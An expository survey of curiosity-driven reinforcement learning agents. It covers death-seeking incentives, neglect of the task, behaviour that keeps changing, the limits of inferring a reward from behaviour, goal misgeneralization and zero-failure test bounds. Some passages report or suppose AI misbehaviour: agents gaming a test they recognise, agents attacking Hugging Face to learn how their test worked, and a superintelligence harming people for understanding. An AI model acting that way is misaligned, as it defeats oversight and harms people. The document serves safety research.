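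Some curious agents appear careful, such as the Atari agents that avoided dying because death returned them to familiar scenes. Burda and colleagues describe this behaviour in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks that disappear when hit. The agent keeps the ball in play because a half-demolished wall is hard to predict, while running out of lives brings back the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times.

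This caution depends on where failure leads. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 expects a reward of 0.1 per step if it carries on, which is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If dying returns it to familiar scenes that yield 0.02 per step, dying is worth only 2, and the agent avoids it. But suppose a robot with the same reward formula could fall down a stairwell onto a floor it has never seen, where it would receive 0.5 per step for 30 steps and nothing afterwards. Falling would be worth about 13, more than the 10 from carrying on, so the robot would choose to fall.

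This last step is an inference, because Burda and colleagues did not test what happens when death leads somewhere new or run a controlled comparison to confirm that the familiar restart caused the caution. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, interpret the result the same way and conclude that curiosity-driven exploration cannot ensure safety.

A designer could instead stop all reward at death, but then the agent's caution depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats death as a state with zero reward and shows that idealised agents avoid it if their rewards are positive and seek it if their rewards are negative. Some intrinsic rewards are always negative. Viteri and colleagues analyse one called Square, whose expected value is −Σ q(o)², where q(o) is the probability that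 the agent assigns to observation o. This is −1 when the agent is certain what it will see and −0.5 when two observations are equally likely. If death brought zero reward forever, an agent maximising Square would prefer dying to any continued life.

The 2016 paper also shows that surviving a risk of death makes a Bayesian agent more confident that its environment is safe. A curious agent that survives several such risks by luck could therefore become more willing to take them.

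Letting rewards continue past death causes a different problem when the rewards come from the task. Burda and colleagues, in their work on random network distillation, point out that an agent could collect a reward near the start of a game, deliberately get a "game over", and repeat this forever. They therefore counted future task rewards only up to "game over", but let intrinsic rewards continue past it.

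An agent that avoids failure may still push its equipment beyond its limits. Burda and colleagues trained curious agents to control both paddles in a two-player game of Pong. The rallies became so long that they broke the emulator, the program running the game. The background colours changed at random, and the emulator stopped responding to the agents' actions. Nothing in the paper suggests that the agents were aiming for this.

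### Irreversible steps

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared novelty, information gain and empowerment in a grid world where stepping into lava ends the episode. The agent starts in a corner and can leave only through a bottleneck of walls and lava. It can reach the larger area beyond by a long, reliable route or by a shortcut across ice, where its moves have random results.

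The first type of agent knew its position and the direction it faced, and had to learn what its actions did. For each reward, it ran for five rounds of 10,000 steps. With information gain, it explored most thoroughly but often died, because it kept trying to learn to predict the ice and slipped into the lava. With empowerment, it stayed where it started and never died. With the two rewards added together, it explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there, and discovered more states per death than with information gain alone.

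Flipping a coin known to be fair yields no information gain, but an agent that does not know how slippery the ice is has to find out by trying it repeatedly. If each attempt carried a 5% chance of slipping into lava, an agent making 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of dying at least once. Mantiuk and colleagues add that, in practice, information gain often failed to distinguish pure chance from what the agent could still learn.

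The second type of agent, based on the Dreamer system, learned its own internal description of the world from images. Combining the two rewards gave this agent a smaller advantage. With empowerment alone, it moved around the first room but never got through the bottleneck. In further tests on simpler grids, the information-gain agent fixated on randomly moving walls, much like an agent in front of a noisy television. The novelty agent could get reward more easily, because its internal description kept changing as it learned, so places it had already visited could count as new.

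The study plots deaths over time but doesn't tabulate them, and it covers only five rounds. Falling into the lava was also less final than the paper's term "irreversible" implies, because the agent kept learning after each death. A physical robot may have only one body, so it would need to recognise the danger before its first fall. The empowerment result does little to show how to make an agent safe, because the agent avoided death by doing almost nothing. The grid also contained nobody for an agent seeking control to harm.

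### Conflict with the task and with self-maintenance

Curiosity can hurt an agent's performance even where nothing is fatal. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that a persistent curiosity bonus can keep an agent exploring things it already understands well. To find out how much bonuses change agents' behaviour, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, trained agents on five small grid maps. The agents received task reward only for reaching a goal, with more for reaching it quickly.

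One agent had no bonus. Three others had a count bonus, a bonus for randomness in their choice of actions (policy entropy), or a bonus from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Three more combined these bonuses with Generalized Reward Matching, a correction that in theory prevents a bonus from changing which policy is best for the task. The researchers trained each agent ten times on each map.

They then compared where the trained agents spent their time, using a measure called policy divergence:

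D = (1/N) Σ |S(i, j) − S′(i, j)|

N is the number of steps, 5,000 here, and S and S′ are the numbers of steps that the agents with and without a bonus, respectively, spent on square (i, j). D is 0 if the agents' patterns are identical and 2 if they share no squares. Half of D is the share of its time that one agent would have to spend on different squares to match the other. The table shows the uncorrected results for four of the maps.

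| Bonus | DoorKey, small | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Policy entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Curiosity module | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The uncorrected bonuses hurt performance most clearly on FourRooms, where the agent and the goal start in random places. All three lowered the average task reward, although the count bonus did so only slightly. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues think the bonuses probably distracted the agents from the goal. Agents with the entropy and curiosity-module bonuses spent much of their training in or near the first room.

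Bonuses helped on other maps. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open two doors in the right order. It failed to learn a good policy in two of ten runs without a bonus, but learned one in all ten with either the count bonus or the curiosity module. On a larger version of DoorKey, in which the agent needs a key to reach the goal, only agents with a count bonus learned the task, in four of ten runs without the correction and six of ten with it.

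A high divergence is not necessarily bad, since the agent without a bonus may itself have learned a poor policy. It is also unclear how much of the divergence the bonuses caused, because some variation between training runs is normal and the paper doesn't report how far two agents without a bonus differ from each other. The correction raised the divergence in seven of the twelve combinations of bonus and map and lowered it in five, so it did not reliably bring behaviour closer to that of the agent without a bonus. The correction's guarantee concerns the best policy, which an agent may not reach in limited training. The length of training is also unclear, because the paper gives it as 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million in different places.

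The task may also include keeping the agent in working order. Al-Husaini and Rolf tested this in *Getting Priorities Right*, using two grid worlds of 7 by 7 and 7 by 20 squares. The agent's energy fell by 0.1 with every move, and certain squares damaged its physical health. It could restore both on other squares. It started in an isolated corner with few resources, and richer ones lay further away, so some exploration was useful.

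One agent added its curiosity reward to the others in the usual way. The other used a method called C-MORE, which combines the expected totals Vₖ for the different objectives as

V = −Σ exp(−(Vₖ − cₖ))

where a higher cₖ gives objective k a higher priority. The researchers set c to 5 for energy and health and to 0 for curiosity. If the expected totals for energy and curiosity are both 0, one more unit of energy raises V by about 94, while one more unit of curiosity raises it by only 0.63. Once the energy total reaches 5, a unit of either is worth the same. In a plain sum with equal weights, by contrast, a unit of curiosity can always make up for a lost unit of energy, however little energy is left.

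Each agent ran ten times for 100,000 steps. When the researchers treated energy and health as one objective, the plain-sum agent's total for that objective was significantly negative in 43.77% of time steps in the small world and 91.37% in the large one, compared with 1.07% and 2.15% for C-MORE. When they treated energy and health separately, the plain-sum agent's energy total was negative about 97% of the time in both worlds, compared with 1.74% and 9.89% for C-MORE. C-MORE still explored at least as well as the plain-sum agent, finding the richest squares faster and more consistently in the small world and about equally well in the large one.

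These results are strong evidence against this particular plain sum but weaker evidence against plain sums in general. Each move used 0.1 units of energy, while the formula for the curiosity reward had a maximum of almost 7.9. The researchers chose that scale by hand, and a smaller weight on this reward might have made the agent less reckless. They also tested only one novelty formula and a narrow range of priorities. A negative total did not disable the agent, so the percentages measure how often it neglected its needs rather than how often it broke down.

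### Behaviour that keeps changing

A reward that fades as the agent learns keeps redirecting its behaviour. *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021) followed this process in two simulated robots, an arm with two cubes in a bin and a humanoid with 20 controllable joints. Each trained for 100,000 episodes without any task reward. The curiosity reward grew with the squared error of a model predicting the next state, but could not exceed 1.

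The arm first pushed the cubes around. After about 15,000 episodes it concentrated on the red one, and by about 25,000 it could pick up a cube reliably. Around 40,000 it started deliberately taking objects out of the workspace. Later it balanced cubes on their edges and corners, and after about 80,000 episodes it began trying to move both cubes at once.

Each episode with the arm lasted 20 seconds, so 30,000 episodes amount to about seven days of simulated time. Someone who watched for that long and then approved the arm would have missed the phase in which it carried objects away. This behaviour does no damage in a simulator, but a real arm that did the same with glassware or tools could injure someone nearby, and it would receive the same reward as for lifting a cube inside the bin.

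The humanoid spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. The simulation ended an episode when the robot was about to fall, so staying upright gave it more time to collect reward. Its caution again depended on how the experiment treated failure. After about 40,000 episodes, the robot could catch itself when falling backwards, which led it to discover how to sit down without ending the episode. It then explored exercises on the ground, returned to walking at around 55,000 episodes, and revisited earlier skills with variations after about 70,000.

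To preserve such temporary skills, Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. They used copies from the arm's training to help a new agent learn to lift the red cube. Copies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 helped about as much as a set of hand-designed practice tasks. A frozen policy's behaviour thus depends on when in training the designer saves it.

The timelines come from visual inspection of a single training run per robot, so the episode numbers may not be typical. The researchers report that varied behaviour emerged consistently in both settings. They supported the timelines with measurements of reaching, lifting and walking, but did not measure damage or force. The study is five years old and used small neural networks, so it offers little guidance on how quickly a current system would move from one behaviour to the next.

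### Harm to the agent, the task and other people

In these experiments, the harm is mainly to the agent, which loses lives, dies in lava or runs out of energy, and to its task, which it neglects or performs less well. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on destruction is also about harm to the agent. None of the experiments measures harm to people.

An agent that looks after itself may still endanger others. C-MORE could keep a hospital robot's battery charged, but it would protect patients only if the designer made their safety one of the objectives. Unplugging an infusion pump might be new to the robot and use no energy. An agent rewarded for prediction error may even be especially drawn to people, since a startled patient is harder to predict than a sleeping one. No experiment described here tests that possibility.

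Williams and Yampolskiy suggest that a superintelligent system might torture or kill people to understand them better. This is speculation, since they offer no experiment or formal argument for it.

None of these works documents a real-world injury or loss traced to an explicit curiosity bonus. Williams and Yampolskiy survey the 92 incidents then listed in a public database of AI failures and name no such case, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. They sort the incidents by whether anyone acted with malicious intent and do not record how the systems were rewarded, so the 92 could include an unidentified case involving a curiosity bonus.

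## What observed behaviour reveals about a curiosity drive

These harms are hard to foresee because the past behaviour of an agent with a novelty reward is a poor guide to its next move. Every visit that a tester records lowers the reward for returning to the same place, which makes untested places relatively more attractive.

### Ten rooms and a door

Suppose that at each step a robot can enter one of ten rooms or open a door it has never opened. The robot is given the task rewards in advance, which are 0.52 for each room and 0 for the door. It also receives a count bonus of β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times it has already chosen that option. The robot is greedy, so it chooses the option with the highest total reward at that step and does not plan ahead. The table shows the total reward for a room.

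| Earlier visits to the room | Pay with β = 1 | Pay with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Unopened door, for comparison | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With β = 1, the robot always picks the room it has visited least, so it visits each of the ten rooms four times in the first 40 steps. A fifth visit to a room would earn a reward of 0.52 + 0.447 = 0.967, which is less than the reward for opening the door, so the robot opens the door at step 41. A robot with β = 0.5 never opens the door, because the reward for doing so is 0.5 and the reward for visiting a room is always more than 0.52. If both robots settle ties in the same way, their first 40 steps are identical.

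A longer test would catch the first robot but not every robot like it. With β = 0.6 the door opens at step 561, and with β = 0.55 at step 3,361. For a test of any length, some value of β just above 0.52 delays the opening until after the test ends. Starting the test late doesn't help either. The robot with β = 1 opens the door again at steps 282 and 3,043 and then stops for good, because a fourth opening would yield only 0.5. A tester who arrived after that could watch indefinitely without learning that the robot had ever opened the door.

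A context includes the agent's history, so facing the door after visiting every room four times is a different context from facing it on the first morning. The 40 steps are therefore 40 contexts, each observed once, and step 41 is a new one. Statistical bounds based on a clean record are valid only if future trials resemble past ones, and here they don't, because everything the robot does adds to its history.

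Many agents choose partly at random, which helps a tester a little. Suppose the robot picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(reward/0.1). With β = 1, its chance of opening the door rises from about 1 in 1,800 on the first step to about 1 in 8 once every room has had four visits. With β = 0.5, the chance starts at the same level but rises only to about 1 in 115. The two robots' probabilities therefore diverge before either robot is likely to have opened the door. But a tester can't measure these probabilities from a single run, because the robot never has the same visit counts twice. The tester would need many copies of the robot, all with the same history.

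### Freezing the policy

The example assumes that the robot keeps counting and receiving its bonus. If the designer removes the bonus after step 40, a room yields a reward of 0.52 and the door yields none, so the robot leaves the door shut.

The designer could instead stop the counters but leave the bonus in the decision rule. If this happens after 30 steps, every room is worth 1.02 from then on and the robot never opens the door. If it happens after 40 steps, every room is worth 0.967 and the door is worth 1, so the robot opens the door at every step because the door's count no longer grows. The two robots' records before the freeze differ only in that one made a fourth tour of the rooms. A certificate for a frozen agent therefore has to state what the designer froze and when.

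Most trained policies have no access to a visit counter, and the bonus ends with training, so only the habits it produced remain. If the policy also has no memory, observing it no longer changes how it behaves.

There is only indirect evidence of how strong the leftover habits are. Groth and colleagues preserved their robot arm's skills in saved copies of its policy, which shows that habits can survive in a saved policy. The policy divergence that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured may partly reflect such habits. But neither study removed the bonus and then measured whether the agent still went out of its way for something new.

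### One behaviour, many rewards

Another approach is to use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from the behaviour, and then use that reward to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified a basic obstacle they call degeneracy, which is that a large set of rewards fits the same optimal behaviour. A reward that is equal for all actions fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. A reward of 1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for everything else fits too. Ng and Russell suggested a rule of thumb for picking among the rewards that fit, which is to choose the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

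Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much remains open when an agent chooses with some randomness, as in the exponential rule above. Such an agent reveals more than a greedy one, because the odds between two actions show how much better one of them is. Even so, for any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is a reward that produces exactly the observed policy:

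f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, λ sets how random its choices are, γ is the discount factor, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The function v is the value of each state, which is the reward the agent can expect from there on, including a term that rewards random choice. The policy gives no information about v, so v can be any function of the state.

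For example, take a robot that is always either in a hall or in a storeroom. At each step it stays or crosses over, with equal probability. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9. Choosing v = 0 everywhere gives the first reward in the table, and choosing v = 10 for the storeroom gives the second. (Both columns include an added constant of 0.69, which does not affect behaviour.)

| Action | Indifferent robot | Storeroom-loving robot |
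|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the storeroom | 0 | −9 |
| Stay in the storeroom | 0 | 1 |
| Return to the hall | 0 | 10 |

The second robot loses 9 by going in. If it comes straight out, it gains 10 one step later, which is worth 9 after discounting, so it breaks even. Both robots therefore wander at random, and an observer can't tell them apart in these two rooms, however long they watch.

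Cao and colleagues explain the gap by counting. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy has only 3 independent numbers per state, or 30 in total. That leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state.

The reward in places the agent avoids is even harder to infer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even in unlimited quantity. If the data are the paths of an optimal agent, the reward in states it never visits can be almost anything, as long as entering them would not be worthwhile. A robot that never enters a cupboard may place no value on the contents. It may also value them highly but place an even larger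 penalty on crossing the threshold, in which case it will behave very differently if somebody moves the contents into the corridor.

Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an environment's dynamics change, data on earlier behaviour may leave the expected reward completely undetermined. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. For example, suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it half the time and jams it half the time. A reward of 0 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 10 for opening and −10 for jamming, so both predict the same behaviour. If staff then repair the door so that it always opens, pushing it is worth 0 under the first reward and 10 under the second.

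Skalse and colleagues also point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Certifying a frozen policy on three unchanged, mapped wards requires predicting its behaviour well, but not identifying its reward. The ambiguity matters when the robot reaches the fourth ward, which a curious robot is more likely than most to do.

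All of these results assume the tester knows how the agent turns a reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. It shows that any reward fits any policy if the planner can be chosen freely. The same actions could come from a planner that maximises a reward, one that minimises the negative of that reward, or one that ignores rewards.

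Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd combinations of planner and reward, because some of them are among the simplest. For instance, a planner that ignores rewards can be specified by describing only the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of the description. These arguments depend on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring length, and Armstrong and Mindermann call some of their results semi-formal. They conclude that inferring the reward requires assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation cannot supply.

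Inferring preferences from behaviour is easier for an artificial agent than for a human, since the agent's developer wrote its learning algorithm. But the developer did not write the trained network and may not know how capable it is. A robot that leaves a door shut for a thousand nights may have no interest in what lies behind it, or it may not yet have learned to turn the handle. Its recorded behaviour is the same in both cases, but further learning will change that behaviour only in the second.

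### Changing the environment on purpose

Testers can narrow down an agent's possible rewards by choosing the environments in which they observe it. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let an experimenter choose a series of environments and observe the agent's best policy in each, which rules out some rewards every time. According to Cao and colleagues, testers who choose suitable environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, except for its scale and an added constant.

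Cao and colleagues showed that if an agent chooses with some randomness, observing it in two settings is often enough to determine its reward up to a constant. The agent must pursue the same reward in both, either under two different discount factors or in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics. In the hall and storeroom example, if the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the indifferent robot still enters the storeroom half the time. The other robot enters only about 1.8% of the time, because an excursion now loses 9 in reward and gains only 5. Its behaviour under the two discount factors together determines the whole reward up to a constant in this example.

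A developer could obtain such a pair by training two copies with the same reward and different discount factors. A later paper, *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives a necessary and sufficient test, based on the rank of a matrix, for whether the reward can be identified from several agents. It also describes cases in which the data are good enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment even though the reward remains ambiguous. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) adds that if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factors, the set of rewards that fits the behaviour may exclude the true one. Cao and colleagues also note that when the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can produce large errors in the reward.

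The same approach works on the ten rooms. A tester could build a mock-up in which each room gives a reward of only 0.152 and start a fresh copy of the robot there. If β is above about 0.52, the robot opens the door at step 11. If β is 0.5, it opens the door at step 21. The tester can therefore distinguish these cases after eleven steps, which is impossible from an uneventful record of the original rooms.

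The method depends on the tester knowing the bonus formula. Suppose a robot has a bonus weight of 0.8 and its bonus fades more slowly, with the fourth root of the count instead of the square root. In the mock-up it opens the door at step 21, just like the robot with β = 0.5, so a tester who assumed the square-root formula would have passed it. In the original rooms it opens the door at step 661.

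A novelty reward also fits the theory of Cao and colleagues badly. They treat the reward as a fixed function of state and action, and estimate the policy by counting what the agent does each time it returns to a state. Including the visit counts in the state makes a novelty reward fixed, but then the agent never returns to any state, because the counts only go up. In software, the tester can solve this problem by running many copies of the agent from one saved history. Even with copies, the tester cannot identify the reward of a state the agent cannot reach, which Cao and colleagues prove for tasks of limited length. To learn how much the robot values whatever is behind the door, the tester has to give some copy of it a chance to go there, and should do so in a simulator if the place is dangerous.

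### Trained agents with unintended goals

A designer who knows the training reward still cannot safely assume that the agent pursues it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a correct reward and found that they competently pursued something else once the surroundings changed. None of these experiments involved a curiosity bonus, but they are relevant here because the agents' good performance in training did not reveal their goal.

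In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles along the way. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Before that test, its behaviour could not have shown whether it was following colour or shape.

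A CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level could still have learned either to move right or to reach the final wall. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far. However, the network's estimate of future reward, which guides learning, was highest just before the wall. The part of the agent that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, so a tester who examined only one would have misjudged the other.

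The most direct evidence on leftover habits comes from a game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The researchers then reversed the proportions. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Its behaviour suggested that collecting keys had changed from a means into a goal. If the same can happen with information, an agent could come to seek it for its own sake without ever receiving a curiosity reward.

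Varying the coin's position during training greatly improved the results, even when the coin was placed at random in only 2% of the CoinRun training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment with the same outcome. It also found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this in theorems. It calls a training level distinguishing if pursuing the substitute goal there reduces the agent's true reward by a certain amount. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1, that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, that pursuing the substitute on a distinguishing level lowers the return by more than 0.5, and that training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average. An agent that pursues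 the substitute on every level can then pass as fully trained. If it later meets only distinguishing levels, its average return will be more than 0.5 below the best possible. The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, not that training will produce it.

The proposed remedy is to train against the worst case. Regret is the gap between what the agent earns on a level and what the best policy would earn there. An adversary searches for levels with high regret, and training aims to minimise the highest regret. In theory, a policy that comes within a small margin of this objective also comes within that margin of the best return on any mix of levels from the same collection. In grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal. Regret-based methods were more robust but still failed in some cases.

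The guarantee assumes that the collection includes the levels that matter and that the reward is correct on them. Both assumptions are hard to meet for a curious robot, because the collection would have to include the unopened doors and the reward would have to count the damage behind them. The theorems do suggest including more tests in which curiosity and the task would lead to different actions. If both would lead to the same action in almost all the tests, a perfect score is little evidence of which one the robot is following.

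### Curiosity as an end and as a means

An agent can also gather information because it is useful. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares separates three things that people tend to confuse: enjoying discovery for its own sake, the drive that evolution built into animals, and the behaviour that helps any mind find out how the world works. He accepts that a capable AI will need this behaviour, including noticing surprises and investigating them until it understands them, but he denies that it must therefore value discovery for its own sake. He makes the same argument about survival. An AI sent to fetch coffee can avoid being hit by a truck simply because the accident would prevent it from fetching the coffee.

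*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains how curious behaviour could arise without a curiosity drive. The agent estimates the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out. Say a robot is looking for a missing wheelchair. Looking in a cupboard takes one minute and has a 10% chance of saving 20 minutes of searching. The expected saving is 2 minutes, so the robot looks. If the chance were 1%, the expected saving would be 12 seconds and it would drive past. A robot with a novelty reward might look in both cases, and someone who saw only the first case could not tell the two robots apart.

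Some discoveries are valuable in ways nobody could have calculated beforehand, but according to the page, an agent can learn this too. If odd patches of ground have sometimes hidden something useful, it can adopt a policy of checking them whenever that takes little effort. The page presents this kind of calculation as the most likely method for a superintelligence, but acknowledges that today's language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake. The experiment with keys and chests is a small example of this, at least in the agent's behaviour. Only argument supports the prediction about superintelligence.

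Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees about mature agents but expects designers to need a curiosity drive early in training. An agent at that stage knows nothing, so it cannot work out which information would be useful, or even that information is useful. Later, an agent that understands the world and wants to invent a better solar cell, for example, can seek out surprises because it has learned that this helps, so Byrnes thinks designers can probably turn the drive off.

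The strength of this argument depends on where training starts. The progress on Montezuma's Revenge supports it for agents that learn from scratch and rarely receive a task reward. A comment on Soares's essay suggests that agents could avoid needing a drive by learning from recordings of human behaviour, training in simulators, or pooling the experience of many robots. Language models start from human text, and Dai and colleagues' modest gains from exploration bonuses are weak evidence that such models need a drive less.

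The comment also points out that appearances can mislead in both directions. An agent that explores in the best way for its task may look curious even though it places no value on information itself. Conversely, the developers of a robot fleet could assign each robot one guess about the world and have it act on that guess until the robot succeeds or breaks. Each robot would look stubborn and incurious, and a tester who watched only one would miss that the fleet as a whole was exploring thoroughly.

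The distinction between curiosity and instrumental information-seeking matters for certification because the two change under different conditions. A curiosity drive weakens in familiar places and pushes the agent towards unfamiliar ones, whatever its task, while instrumental information-seeking depends on the task. A hospital robot that ignores medical records while cleaning may start opening them when somebody asks it to find out why a patient has gone missing. Neither motive is safe in itself, since the robot sees the same records whether it opens them for a good reason or out of curiosity.

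### Tests that could separate them

The most direct test is to offer information that is new but useless and deduct task reward for viewing it. Suppose a screen in the corridor shows facts with no bearing on the robot's work, and each look reduces task reward by 0.3. An agent that seeks information only as a means should never look. An agent with a count bonus and β = 1 looks 11 times if it counts every look as the same kind of event, because the bonus is 0.302 on the eleventh look and 0.289 on the twelfth. If it treats every new fact as a new item, it may keep looking as long as the screen shows new facts. Varying the deduction would show how strong the drive is.

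Random static would not attract an agent driven by information gain, so the screen must show something the agent can learn.

It is harder to make sure that the agent treats the information as useless. An agent that has learned to check odd things whenever the loss is small may accept a loss for a few looks for purely practical reasons. Testers could increase the loss, or make the offer on the last step of a task, when the agent has no time left to use what it learns. The last-step offer only works if the agent can tell that the step is the last. Even then, the agent could accept out of habit, just as the agent in the game went on collecting useless keys. Accepting the offer on the last step is therefore good evidence that the agent no longer seeks information only for its use, but it does not show whether a current reward or an old habit is responsible.

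The opposite test uses information that is useful but familiar, such as the reading on a pressure gauge that the robot has checked ten thousand times. An agent that needs the reading will keep checking it whenever the pressure might have changed, while an agent driven only by novelty will stop checking. Many real agents will have both motives, in which case testers would have to vary novelty and usefulness separately and see how much each changes the agent's choices.

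Refusals are weaker evidence than purchases, because the agent may not have understood the offer or the price may have been slightly too high. A capable agent also has a reason to refuse, even if its drive is strong, when it recognises a test and its later freedom depends on the result. Neither Soares nor Byrnes reports running such tests, and the prices and counts above follow from the definitions, not from measurements.

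After a real incident, investigators cannot rely on such controlled offers alone and need other evidence of motive. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research nonprofit METR linked a cyberattack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face to an effort to learn how the test they were taking worked. Its evidence included the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. However, Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on an AI model to analyse the material and were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

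## What a test record without accidents proves

Testers can count a robot's accidents even if they cannot tell why it behaves as it does. A hospital has little need to know whether a robot is curious if good evidence shows that it rarely hurts anyone. A calculation can show how much evidence a record without accidents provides, but it depends on assumptions that a curiosity drive tends to undermine.

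### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a robot has the same chance p of causing an accident on every night shift, and the shifts are independent, so one night's outcome has no effect on another's. The chance of a clean shift is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean shifts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set the chance of the clean record to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

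Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 shifts without an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of an accident is about 3% per shift. If the true chance were higher, such a record would occur less than 5% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses, not the probability that this robot's accident chance is below the bound.

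| Highest chance of an accident per shift | Clean shifts needed at 95% confidence | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 years |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 8,200 years |

A hospital therefore cannot establish a one-in-a-million bound by trying the robot out on its wards. Even with a hundred robots, the trial would take 82 years. If one accident occurs during testing, the testers can still establish the 1% bound, but they need 473 shifts instead of 299.

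Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that fails with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for the first failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

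Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, get a similar result from Bayesian statistics, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs. If an observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without an accident, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Strong prior beliefs that the program is safe improve these odds, but then the odds come mostly from those beliefs. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more without an accident essentially has to believe the program is safe before the test begins.

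A developer's track record could justify such a belief, though only a modest one. If n earlier products all met the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the next one will meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior knowledge. Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the new product falls short. The formula assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. A robot with a new intrinsic reward might be too different from its predecessors for the formula to apply.

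Later work uses conservative Bayesian inference to try to avoid exaggerating prior evidence. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) and a follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), find that prior knowledge can help substantially if a vehicle's design gives strong reason to expect safety before it goes on the road. For a curious robot, that reason might come from formal verification or runtime limits on what it can do.

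### Test miles for self-driving cars

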